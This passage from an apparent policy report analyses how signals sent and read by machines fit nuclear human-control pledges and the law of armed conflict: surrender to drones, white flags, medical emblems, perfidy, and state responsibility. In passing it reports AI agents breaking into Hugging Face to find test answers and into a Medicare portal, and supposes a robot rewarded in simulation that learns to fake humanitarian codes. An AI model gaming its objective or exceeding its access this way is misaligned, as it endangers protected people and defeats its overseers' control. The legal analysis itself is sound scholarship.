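Results from public samples alone deserve little weight as a guide to how governments would respond to signals sent through machines. In general, ordinary people are often reasonable substitutes for politicians in experiments, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which the two groups' responses pointed in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. But other studies have found bigger gaps on nuclear questions, and the MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study were much less impressed by automated threats than the public was.

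AI models are weaker substitutes. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that AI models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne argues that simulations can become powerful once researchers have measured such differences. For now, their results are most useful as evidence about the AI models themselves, which could matter if governments use them as advisers. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Their multiple-choice format also left out private messages and requests for more information, two of the most useful things a government can try when it doesn't understand a signal.

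Real cases can provide a check on the experiments. Pakistan's officers doubted that the Indian missile was an attack, while Payne's models tended to treat accidents as deliberate. But the missile arrived in peacetime and the models were already in a simulated crisis, so neither is a good guide to what officers would do at the height of a real crisis.

### Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

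Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons (May 2026) |
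| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022, noted again in its 2026 report) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
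| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The American and French promises cover both the launch and the information that reaches the decision-maker, while the 2024 statement by presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision to use the weapons. That statement would allow an AI model to assess the warning data, draft the options and recommend one, as long as a person approved the launch. That person might simply trust the machine, a habit that researchers call automation bias. Another Arms Control Association page, from 2026, describes the "human in the loop" principle as necessary but "woefully insufficient".

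Governments also don't agree on what the terms for human control mean. In the American definition, a human "in the loop" has to select and authorise each target, while one "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity on national positions or key concepts. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle.

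Promises not to automate nuclear launch are weak signals, because a government that planned to do so could make the same promise as one that didn't. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to hand the launch decision to a machine anyway. To verify such a promise, inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret software a state owns, and an operator could change it after they left.

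A government's motive for automating its launch system affects how easily others would notice. If it wants to frighten its rivals, it has to tell them about the system and so breaks its promise openly, as Putin does in the British experiment. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might automate in secret, because the system could still retaliate after their deaths. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep its word, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. Those states would also have the most reason to hide the system if they feared that a stronger rival would attack it first.

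## The law of armed conflict on signals that machines send and read

The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch are political, and no court could enforce them. Other signals have had legal force for more than a century. An army must not attack soldiers who surrender or ambulances that show a red cross, and it may not use either signal as a trick. The drafters of these rules assumed that people would send and read these signals. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to drones and ground robots, and future weapons may meet a surrendering soldier with no operator watching.

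Lawyers also use "signalling" to mean the guidance that existing law gives states considering a new weapon. The two senses are connected, because a weapon will recognise a surrender only if its designers had a reason to make it do so.

### Existing law as guidance for weapon designers

The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (not the Jensen who led the nuclear benchmark described earlier) uses the word in this sense. In *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (2015), he argues that states can work out from the law of armed conflict (LOAC) which technologies they may turn into weapons, and how. For example, a state that wants armed robots already knows they must be able to comply with the rules protecting civilians, so it can design for this from the start and drop any design that could never comply. Jensen therefore sees no legal need to ban a weapon before armies have used it, though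 he accepts that there may be moral or political reasons to do so.

His evidence is a century of weapons that some people thought the law could not control. The table follows his account, except for the 2017 treaty.

| Weapon | Attempts to ban or restrict it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balloons | An 1899 conference in The Hague rejected a permanent ban on dropping explosives from them, but agreed to a five-year moratorium | A 1907 conference renewed the moratorium without Germany, Russia or France, and it had no force in the First World War |
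| Submarines | Britain called for a ban in 1921; a 1930 treaty instead applied the rules for surface ships | About 40 states accepted the rules, but both sides almost completely disregarded them in the Second World War |
| Aircraft | Lawyers drafted special rules in 1923 | States never formally adopted them, so only customary law governed bombing in the Second World War |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties limit their numbers and spread; a 2017 treaty bans them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined | In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them to ensure its survival |
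| Cyber weapons | Some states called for bans on particular tools | States generally agree that existing law applies, but not how |

Jensen concludes that existing law gave states enough guidance each time, but his own examples make this hard to accept. Wartime navies ignored the rules that required a submarine crew to put a merchant ship's passengers and sailors in a safe place before sinking it. Jensen replies that the general duty to distinguish military from civilian targets was capable of preventing atrocities at sea, but it may still have failed to prevent them. The rules on bombing became more specific only after air forces had destroyed whole cities. The history better supports the narrower claim that states rarely give up a useful weapon before they know what it can do.

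Designers receive this guidance mainly through weapon reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but has required its own reviews since before the protocol took effect. In Jensen's description of the American procedure, a military lawyer receives the weapon's design, specifications and intended use, and compares them with the law and with reviews of similar weapons. If there is a problem, the developer can change the weapon or abandon it. Legal advisers assess the weapon again when commanders use it, and what they learn informs later reviews.

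Reviews work less well for a weapon that changes after testing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, addresses this problem in a position paper first published in October 2025. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that a state must repeat the review whenever machine learning alters how a weapon selects or attacks its targets. The review of a weapon that learned on every mission would always be out of date. The ICRC also notes that states disagree about the limits that existing law imposes, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews, so they do little to reassure a rival.

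States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and Jensen and the ICRC draw opposite lessons from the ban. Jensen considers it a rare exception, since states usually need experience of a weapon before they can regulate it well. The ICRC counts it among the most successful bans, because no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. It contrasts this with anti-personnel mines, which some military powers refuse to renounce before their potential enemies do.

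Both could be right. Early bans may work well because states agree to them only for weapons they don't much want. If so, the ban on blinding lasers is a poor guide to autonomous weapons, which many armies want and some already use against missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC has a better case for an early ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, because it says autonomous weapons are currently used against objects.

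Jensen's later work with Hofstetter, *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict* (2026), also favours "recalibration" of the existing rules over wholesale reform. However, Hofstetter and Jensen expect new technology to put increasing pressure on basic concepts such as what counts as an attack.

### A treaty postponed

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, and the area, duration and scale of their use. Armies could use them only where there were no civilians, and a human supervisor would have to be able to step in and switch them off.

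The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states banned blinding lasers. Its 128 parties ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in which 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued, much as Jensen does, that existing law already governs these weapons.

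Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and that mention was gone. Løvold clearly sides with the treaty's supporters, and the talks were closed, but JURIST reports the same outcome. A group of government experts will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether to make it binding.

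The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The experts may produce a useful text, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028. The treaty's supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would do little in a crisis between nuclear powers. For now, the rules on surrender, emblems, markings and perfidy all predate autonomous weapons that can read a signal.

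### Surrendering to a drone

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The article doesn't specify how they must express that intention or who must be there to see it.

In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The Wall Street Journal reported that its crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, one robot exploded at a dugout, and as another approached, soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian troops.

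These surrenders were legally straightforward because people were watching through the cameras. An operator who sees a surrender on a screen has the same duty to hold fire as a rifleman who sees it across a field. Accepting a surrender by drone is harder in practice, because a drone can't search a prisoner or treat a wound, and its crew may lose the video link. A lack of troops who can reach the surrendered soldiers doesn't justify killing them, since Additional Protocol I requires a force to release fighters it captures in unusual conditions and can't evacuate.

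Ukraine had tried to agree on a code in advance. In late 2022 its "I Want to Live" project, which helps Russian soldiers to surrender, published instructions for surrendering to a drone. Like the American navy's notice to Soviet submarines in 1962, the instructions help only people who have received and trust them.

Without an operator, the weapon itself would have to recognise the gesture. The ICRC warns that a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognise, because they may be unconscious or move incoherently from pain. A person's status can also change within seconds, after the user has activated the weapon and can no longer judge each target.

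Designers face a trade-off between attacking soldiers who are surrendering and sparing soldiers who are still fighting, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in every 100 soldiers that a weapon sees is surrendering. Its software recognises 95 per cent of them, but also mistakes 2 per cent of those still fighting for surrendering soldiers. Only 32 per cent of the soldiers it spares are then surrendering. A commander who finds this too generous could choose a stricter setting, which spares just 0.1 per cent of the fighters but recognises only 60 per cent of the surrenders. Now 86 per cent of the soldiers it spares are surrendering, but it attacks 40 per cent of those who try to surrender.

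The user couldn't simply blame the software for those deaths. Article 41 protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering. If a human observer would have seen the raised hands, a commander who chose a weapon that couldn't detect them has a weak defence. The ICRC argues that using such weapons against people may in some circumstances amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It thinks this is especially likely if an army uses them in swarms.

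Unlike artillery shells, some autonomous weapons pick out individuals. Such a weapon is close enough to detect a person, and often close enough for a camera to show what that person is doing. This weakens the objection that artillery crews can't see who is surrendering in a distant trench either, and that shelling a trench is not in itself a denial of quarter. The comparison with artillery is better for a drone that an operator has locked onto a soldier, if the soldier raises his hands after the last moment at which anyone could stop the drone.

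A machine can't itself surrender, because Article 41 protects people. An uncrewed boat that stops and switches off its weapons is still military equipment, and the enemy may capture or sink it. But a machine can communicate people's surrender. A robot can bring out a surrender note from soldiers in a bunker, which serves the same purpose as a cardboard sign held up by the soldiers.

### White flags

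States disagree on what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as an offer to surrender, while others, including the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire, treat it as a request to talk.

This would matter to anyone programming a weapon, because the two meanings protect different people. If the flag means surrender, the weapon has to spare everyone surrendering under it. If it means a request to talk, the Hague Regulations of 1907 protect the negotiator and any accompanying trumpeter, bugler or drummer, flag-bearer and interpreter, but the unit behind them may still be fighting. A weapon programmed with the French reading might spare a platoon that only wanted to negotiate, while one programmed with the American reading might fire on a platoon that had given up. The safest design would hold fire and call a human officer,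 which works only if the weapon has a link to one.

A drone could carry a white flag and a message, but it's unclear whether the enemy would have to spare it, since the 1907 rules protect a person with authority to negotiate. The ban on misusing the flag applies either way, so deliberately sending an attack drone under a white flag would be unlawful even if the attack failed.

### A red cross that sensors can't see

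An uncrewed vehicle that only evacuates the wounded can validly display the red cross, because medical transport is protected for its function and the emblem makes that function visible. Ensuring that other machines detect the emblem is harder.

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) explains why a painted cross may not protect a medical vehicle from an autonomous weapon. (This Hinck is not the one who co-wrote the work on cyber indictments.) The paper's example is SMArt 155, an artillery munition that searches for targets by itself. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks without an operator's approval if two of the three match. A painted cross changes none of these. Armies often use the same model of armoured vehicle for combat and medical work, so the medical version could match on shape and material alone.

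Anyone who fires such a munition must therefore look for medical vehicles first. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the ICRC argues that a weapon's technical features don't fulfil this duty by themselves. If the attackers can't check the area, they may have to use a different weapon.

Additional Protocol I already lets medical units identify themselves with lights, radio signals and other electronic means. Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that combines several of these, such as radar signals, radio tags and infrared markings, so that a weapon can detect at least one. They suggest that a medical signal could override everything else the weapon detects. Such an emblem would be much more reliable in bad weather or at long range, if states fit their weapons with receivers. It would also give the enemy a strong reason to forge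 the signal, so Hinck and colleagues consider encryption and ways to authenticate it.

### Flags and national markings

The rules on national markings differ for air, sea and land. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) applies them to uncrewed vehicles in wars between states.

| Vehicle | Own markings | False markings | Difficulty when uncrewed |
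|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | Must show nationality and military character when taking part in hostilities | Forbidden | Nobody could read the markings on a very small drone in flight |
| Warship | Must show its own flag before opening fire | May fly a false flag until then, but may not pose as a hospital ship or another protected vessel | A flag is little use beyond visual range |
| Underwater vehicle | Not always required | May look like a fish | Nobody can see its markings when it is submerged |
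| Land vehicle | Not required | May not misuse enemy or neutral markings | A human-shaped robot could be mistaken for a civilian |

Some aircraft are already so small that marking them is a problem. The DelFly Micro, a drone under development when Henderson and colleagues wrote, weighs three grams and has a ten-centimetre wingspan. They thought that a new custom might be forming under which small unarmed drones need no markings, but that it was too early to tell for armed ones. They also proposed that human-shaped robots wear something like a uniform, because enemy troops who had met unmarked ones might start shooting at civilians.

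The people who fly a drone have to identify themselves too. The crew of a marked military aircraft arguably needs no uniform, since the aircraft's markings identify them. Henderson and colleagues argue that this exception doesn't apply to a drone's military crew, who should wear uniform however far away they sit.

None of these rules stops a state from copying the shape of an enemy's drone, as the United States did with the Shahed, because a shape isn't a flag or a national marking. But Additional Protocol I forbids the use of enemy insignia in attacks, which would cover painting Iranian insignia on the copy and attacking with it. An unmarked copy might break the marking rule if a one-way attack drone counts as an aircraft rather than a missile.

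An uncrewed vessel can show its nationality by broadcasting its identity over radio, as many ships already do. But the rule on false flags is based on the assumption that the enemy will see a ship raise its real flag before it fires, and it gives little guidance on electronic identities. A weapon system might let an enemy ship come close if it accepts a false broadcast, or sink a neutral ship if it can't read a true one.

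### Perfidy and lawful tricks

Deception is legal in war unless it exploits the protection that the law itself gives. Under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a trick is unlawful perfidy if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone does something that invites an adversary's confidence.
2. The confidence is about legal protection, so the adversary believes that the law protects them or obliges them to protect someone else.
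3. Whoever does it intends to betray that confidence.
4. The trick leads to an adversary's death, injury or capture.

Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is the classic case of perfidy. Ruses are lawful tricks that mislead the enemy about things other than legal protection. Russia's unarmed Gerbera drones are a ruse when they draw Ukrainian fire, because they don't persuade anyone that the law protects them. Henderson and colleagues think it is lawful to make a drone look like a bird, because birds have no special protection in war. In cyber operations, they would count it as perfidy to lure someone into an ambush with a fake invitation to meet the ICRC. Labelling a military website as civilian would also be perfidy if it led to death, injury or capture, but leaving it unlabelled would not.

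Because of the fourth condition, Article 37 doesn't apply if a false medical signal leads only to the destruction of robots. A separate rule against improper use of the red cross does apply, because it doesn't require death, injury or capture. The United States and Israel, which haven't joined Additional Protocol I, dispute how much harm the ban on perfidy requires. India, Pakistan and Iran haven't ratified the protocol either, though older treaties and customary law also forbid treacherous killing.

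Suspicions of perfidy can last for decades without evidence. In 1941 the German raider Kormoran sank the Australian cruiser Sydney. Sydney had come so close that it lost its advantage, and some people concluded that the Germans must have faked a surrender or an emergency to lure it in. In 2009 an official inquiry discussed such theories over 34 pages and found no evidence for any of them.

### A false medical convoy that fools an AI system

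The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with an imaginary attack. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit humanitarian codes, move like a medical evacuation, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected units. The system recommends not attacking them, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation and holds fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release armed drones that kill people on the defending side.

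Three of the four conditions are easy to establish. The convoy transmitted false medical signals, its designers or operators planned to exploit them, and people died. The fourth is harder because Article 37 requires that an adversary be led to "believe" something. The defenders' software calculated that the convoy was probably medical, and it is doubtful that this counts as belief. If the law requires a human to be deceived, Article 37 would not cover this attack.

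White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that a system should count as relying on a signal if the signal causes it to do what the law would require for a protected target. They point out that the rule is meant to keep protective signals trustworthy so that armies can safely respect them. Without the rule, the armies that programmed their weapons most carefully to spare ambulances would be the easiest to attack, and would have a strong incentive to make their weapons ignore medical signals.

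This is persuasive as a reading of what states owe each other. It is a weaker basis for convicting someone of a war crime, because criminal courts have to interpret offences strictly, and the International Criminal Court's definition of treacherous killing refers to the confidence or belief of persons. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the convoy deceived the officers who set up the defence. Those officers let the system withhold fire from medical vehicles because they trusted medical signals, and the attackers betrayed that trust even if no officer was watching the screen. White, Kwik and Velenczei come close to this argument when they treat such machines as extensions of human decision-making.

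Machines could also deceive each other with signals that no person would recognise. For example, an attacker might find a pattern of radio noise that an enemy's software classifies as a medical convoy. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat this like a false emblem if the attacker did it deliberately. That seems right, and it suggests that the difference between perfidy and ordinary electronic warfare lies in the mistake the attacker was trying to cause. Using noise to make a convoy look like an empty road is a ruse, but using it to make the convoy look like ambulances or civilian cars exploits a legal protection.

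The evidence would be hard to get, because the defenders would need their own recordings to show what their system received, and probably the attackers' files to prove intent. A trick that fools one copy of a system may also fool every other copy, so an attacker could use it across a whole front before the defenders understood why their weapons had not fired.

### Deception that nobody planned

White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their argument to deliberate deception and leave open the case of a machine that learns the deception by itself, which could happen without any malice. Suppose engineers train a supply robot in simulation and reward it for getting through enemy territory. The robot tries many radio signals, and the simulated enemy doesn't shoot when it transmits a humanitarian code, so it learns to transmit the code every time. Soldiers at the front later use the robot in an attack.

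No person intended to betray anyone's confidence, so the attack doesn't fit Article 37. The robot pursued a goal in a way that its makers hadn't foreseen, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. White, Kwik and Velenczei ask whether the law should apply a standard of foreseeability or recklessness to such cases. Developers would struggle to argue that this shortcut was unforeseeable, because AI systems have found unwanted shortcuts so many times before.

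Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids improper use of the red cross emblem and of the official medical signals. It requires misuse to be deliberate only for other protective signs, such as the white flag. A state might therefore break the rule even if its robot had learned to send a medical signal without anyone's knowledge, although that would also depend on when the law holds a state responsible for its machine's actions.

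Intent is easier to establish after the first incident. A commander who reads the logs, sees why the robot keeps getting through and sends it out again has chosen to use the trick. Article 36 reviewers could look for the trick before the system is used by testing whether it ever imitates protected signals. Engineers can block the known codes fairly easily, but a filter wouldn't stop a robot from discovering a pattern of noise with the same effect.

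### The digital emblem

The false convoy succeeds partly because its attackers can copy medical codes. Since 2020 the ICRC has been working with researchers on a digital emblem, a mark for computer systems that is much harder to forge. It would identify the servers, devices and data of medical services and of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Hackers and self-spreading programs could then detect that they had reached a protected system.

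One of the main designs, called ADEM, comes from researchers at ETH Zurich and uses digital signatures of the kind that could have authenticated the Valdai mission file. A hospital would use it as follows:

1. The hospital creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking.
2. An authority such as a government signs a statement that this public key belongs to a protected hospital.
3. The hospital signs a short message saying that a particular internet address is protected, and makes it available there.
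4. A visitor's software checks the hospital's signature, then the authority's, and decides whether it trusts that authority.

The visitor can check for an emblem without revealing that it is doing so. Attackers most need to check, and they wouldn't if checking exposed them. The check can take a fraction of a second, so an AI agent could make it before every intrusion, but only if its developers had instructed it to.

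In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on a digital emblem. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems. As of 2026 the emblem still lacks the legal force that treaties give a painted red cross. States could give it that force by amending the technical annex to Additional Protocol I or by agreeing to a new protocol.

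The most common objection is that a digital emblem would also help attackers find targets. A criminal gang that extorts money from hospitals could search the internet for emblems to find victims. The painted cross can likewise guide an enemy who wants to hit hospitals. The added risk is small for a large hospital, whose website already carries its name. It is much greater for an aid agency's server that nobody could otherwise identify, or for a military clinic whose network might reveal where troops are. Such organisations could leave the emblem off without losing their legal protection, but an attacker could then more easily claim an honest mistake.

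Cryptography also can't prove that a mark is truthful. It shows who vouched for a system, and a government disguising an attack could vouch for its own false hospital. A signed version of the convoy's codes would have fooled the defenders just as well if they trusted the attacking state's authority to identify its own medical units. But the signature would help investigators afterwards, because the state would have to admit signing the codes or claim that someone had stolen its secret key.

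## When a state answers for its machine, and what proof an accuser needs

Suppose investigators prove that the false medical codes were signed with a government's secret key. The government can still reply that nobody ordered the deception, that a contractor built the robot, or that the machine learned the trick by itself. The rules of state responsibility determine whether any of these replies works. These rules apply in peacetime as well as war, so they also cover stray missiles, drones over airports and break-ins by AI agents.

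### How conduct becomes an act of the state

The standard text is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Whether a breach requires intent depends on the obligation.

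A state's conduct includes the official conduct of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services. Under Article 7, this holds even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the classic case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. The Spanish government explained in 1898 that without such a rule, other governments could seldom prove whether an official had been following orders. With a military drone, the accuser likewise need not prove that somebody gave the order. If a local Iranian commander attacked Nakhchivan without permission, Iran was still responsible.

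Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the people involved act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state can also adopt private conduct afterwards by treating it as its own, but approval alone is not enough. Iran did this after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure Washington.

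None of these articles mentions machines. Leys expects that a state whose autonomous weapon fires first may argue that the weapon acted, not the state. In a report for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found it unclear whether only people could exercise a state's legal agency or a weapon could exercise some of it too. But the state's argument is weak if soldiers switched the weapon on, because they are an organ of the state and the weapon is one of the means at their disposal, like the Mexican officers' guns. If the argument succeeded, a state could escape responsibility by making its weapons more autonomous.

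### Stray drones, proxies and a company's AI agent

The table applies the four rules to machines like those in the earlier cases.

| Example | Organ of the state? | Instructions or control? | If it went beyond orders | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military drone that strays | Yes | Not needed | Still the state's act | Not needed |
| Proxy with a commercial drone | No | Yes, if the state ordered or controlled the flight | Not the state's act if it clearly went beyond the mission, unless the state had effective control | Only if the state claims the flight as its own |
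| Private company's AI agent | No | Only if the state directed the break-in | Normally the company's own act | Only if the state claims the break-in as its own |
| Military drone that jamming pushes over a border | Yes, of the launching state | Not needed | Still the launching state's act | Not needed |

If a military drone strays, the state can dispute that it broke a rule or plead *force majeure*. That plea covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. A storm that blows an aircraft over a border may qualify, but harm caused by neglect does not, even if it was accidental. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship at rifle practice killed an officer on the USS Chattanooga as it entered a Chinese harbour. The United States obtained reparation by arguing that the French officers in charge had not taken proper precautions.

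The missile that India fired into Pakistan in 2022 is a similar case. India's armed forces launched it and India blamed human error, so a plea of *force majeure* would probably fail. India was very likely responsible for violating Pakistan's airspace and for the damage, although it had not meant to attack anyone.

Unpredictable weapons could make such excuses easier, because a state can say that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Some experts consulted by Boulanin and colleagues therefore want strict liability, which would make the state pay even if the failure was unforeseeable. The army whose supply robot learned on its own to imitate an ambulance would then have to pay too.

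If Russian jamming pushes a Ukrainian drone into Latvia, the flight is Ukraine's act and the jamming is Russia's. Ukraine has a reasonable plea of *force majeure* the first time. The plea gets weaker with each further drone, because Ukraine could change the route or fit a device that destroys the drone when it leaves its course. Russia's responsibility towards Latvia is harder to establish, because Latvia would need to prove both that Russia jammed the drone and that the jamming broke an obligation owed to Latvia.

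Whether a state answers for a proxy's acts depends mainly on how much control it had. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force it had financed, but not for the contras' abuses in general. To make the United States answer for those abuses, Nicaragua had to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", which a state has if it helps to plan and supervise a force's operations as well as paying and equipping it.

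The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding an individual's guilt and which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the International Court kept to the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. That test is harder for an accuser to meet than overall control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure that a militia launched a drone at an air base. If it did, they are 80 per cent sure that a neighbouring state helps to plan and supervise the militia's operations. If that is also true, they are 70 per cent sure that the state directed this particular attack. The probability of overall control is then 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.80), but the probability of effective control is only 53 per cent (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70).

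The looser test helps only against organised forces. For individuals and loose groups, the *Tadić* judges also required specific instructions or later public approval. If somebody recruited over Telegram flies a shop-bought drone over a port, the accuser therefore needs evidence of the order under either test. A state that wants to frighten its rival can hint that it was behind the flight without claiming it, because adoption under Article 11 has to be clear and unequivocal.

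A state is even less likely to answer for a private company's AI agent. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, so on the known facts the intrusion was not an act of the United States. The law generally treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state. But if the law gives a company governmental powers, such as defending military networks, the state answers for how the company uses them, even if the company disobeys instructions.

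An investigator can learn little about which rule applies from the brand of the model, because a company's test team and an army can use the same one. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe agreements from late 2024 under which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made models available to American defence or security agencies.

Suppose a ministry hires a company to research foreign military budgets, and the company's AI agent breaks into a defence ministry's network to get them. A court would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. In general, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not take on the risk that the contractor will break the law. But the state can be responsible for its own inaction if it learns that a company on its territory is running an agent inside a foreign network and does nothing, although some governments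 doubt that international law imposes a duty to act against cyber operations.

### Threats and promises made by machines

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if using force in a given situation would be illegal, so is threatening to use it. A warning to fire on invaders is therefore lawful if the firing would be lawful self-defence. The Court did not treat nuclear deterrence as illegal in itself, because its legality depends on the use of force the state has in mind.

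A machine's act counts as a threat only if it is attributable to a state and conveys a readiness to use force. An uncrewed warship conveys that readiness when it aims its weapons at a foreign ship and orders it to leave, while a drone that flies over a base and leaves does not clearly do so.

The sender's private intentions may matter less. In 2000 a Surinamese naval patrol told an oil rig licensed by Guyana to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences. An officer later testified that he had no instructions to use force, but in 2007 an arbitral tribunal still found that the order was an unlawful threat. A recorded warning that nobody planned to enforce could be unlawful for the same reason. It is less clear that a warning sent through a malfunction would be unlawful.

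The automated threat in the British experiment, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear launches if NATO responds, would plainly be illegal. An invader has no right to use force against states that come to the victim's defence. Automated retaliation by a defender is a harder case. Self-defence must be proportionate, and a system that responds in the same way to one missile and to a hundred can't ensure that. A defender's automated threat could therefore be illegal even if a leader could lawfully threaten to respond as the attack required.

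A state can bind itself by a statement, without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere through public statements by its president and ministers. A statement binds the state only if the state intends to be bound, the terms are clear, and the speaker has authority to commit it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority automatically. The Commission stresses that authority to commit a state is separate from attribution. A soldier who shoots someone can make the state responsible for the shooting, but can't make promises on its behalf.

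An AI system has no authority of its own to bind a state. If a foreign minister declares that the country will honour the safe routes its uncrewed ships broadcast, the broadcasts might bind the state because the minister's promise covers them. A ceasefire offer from a chatbot on a ministry's website would bind nobody, and neither would one from a deepfake of the minister. But if the state's drone sinks a ship that relied on an unauthorised safe-route message, the state still has to answer for the sinking.

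### What an accuser has to prove

The Commission left questions of proof out of its articles, so the main guidance comes from judgments. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) concerned two British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, with the loss of more than 40 lives. Britain alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. The court ruled that such a grave charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and it never established who laid the mines.

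Britain won anyway, on its other argument, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court refused to presume Albania responsible just because the mines were in its waters. But a foreign victim may be unable to get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided it left no reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, so the Court inferred that it knew about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

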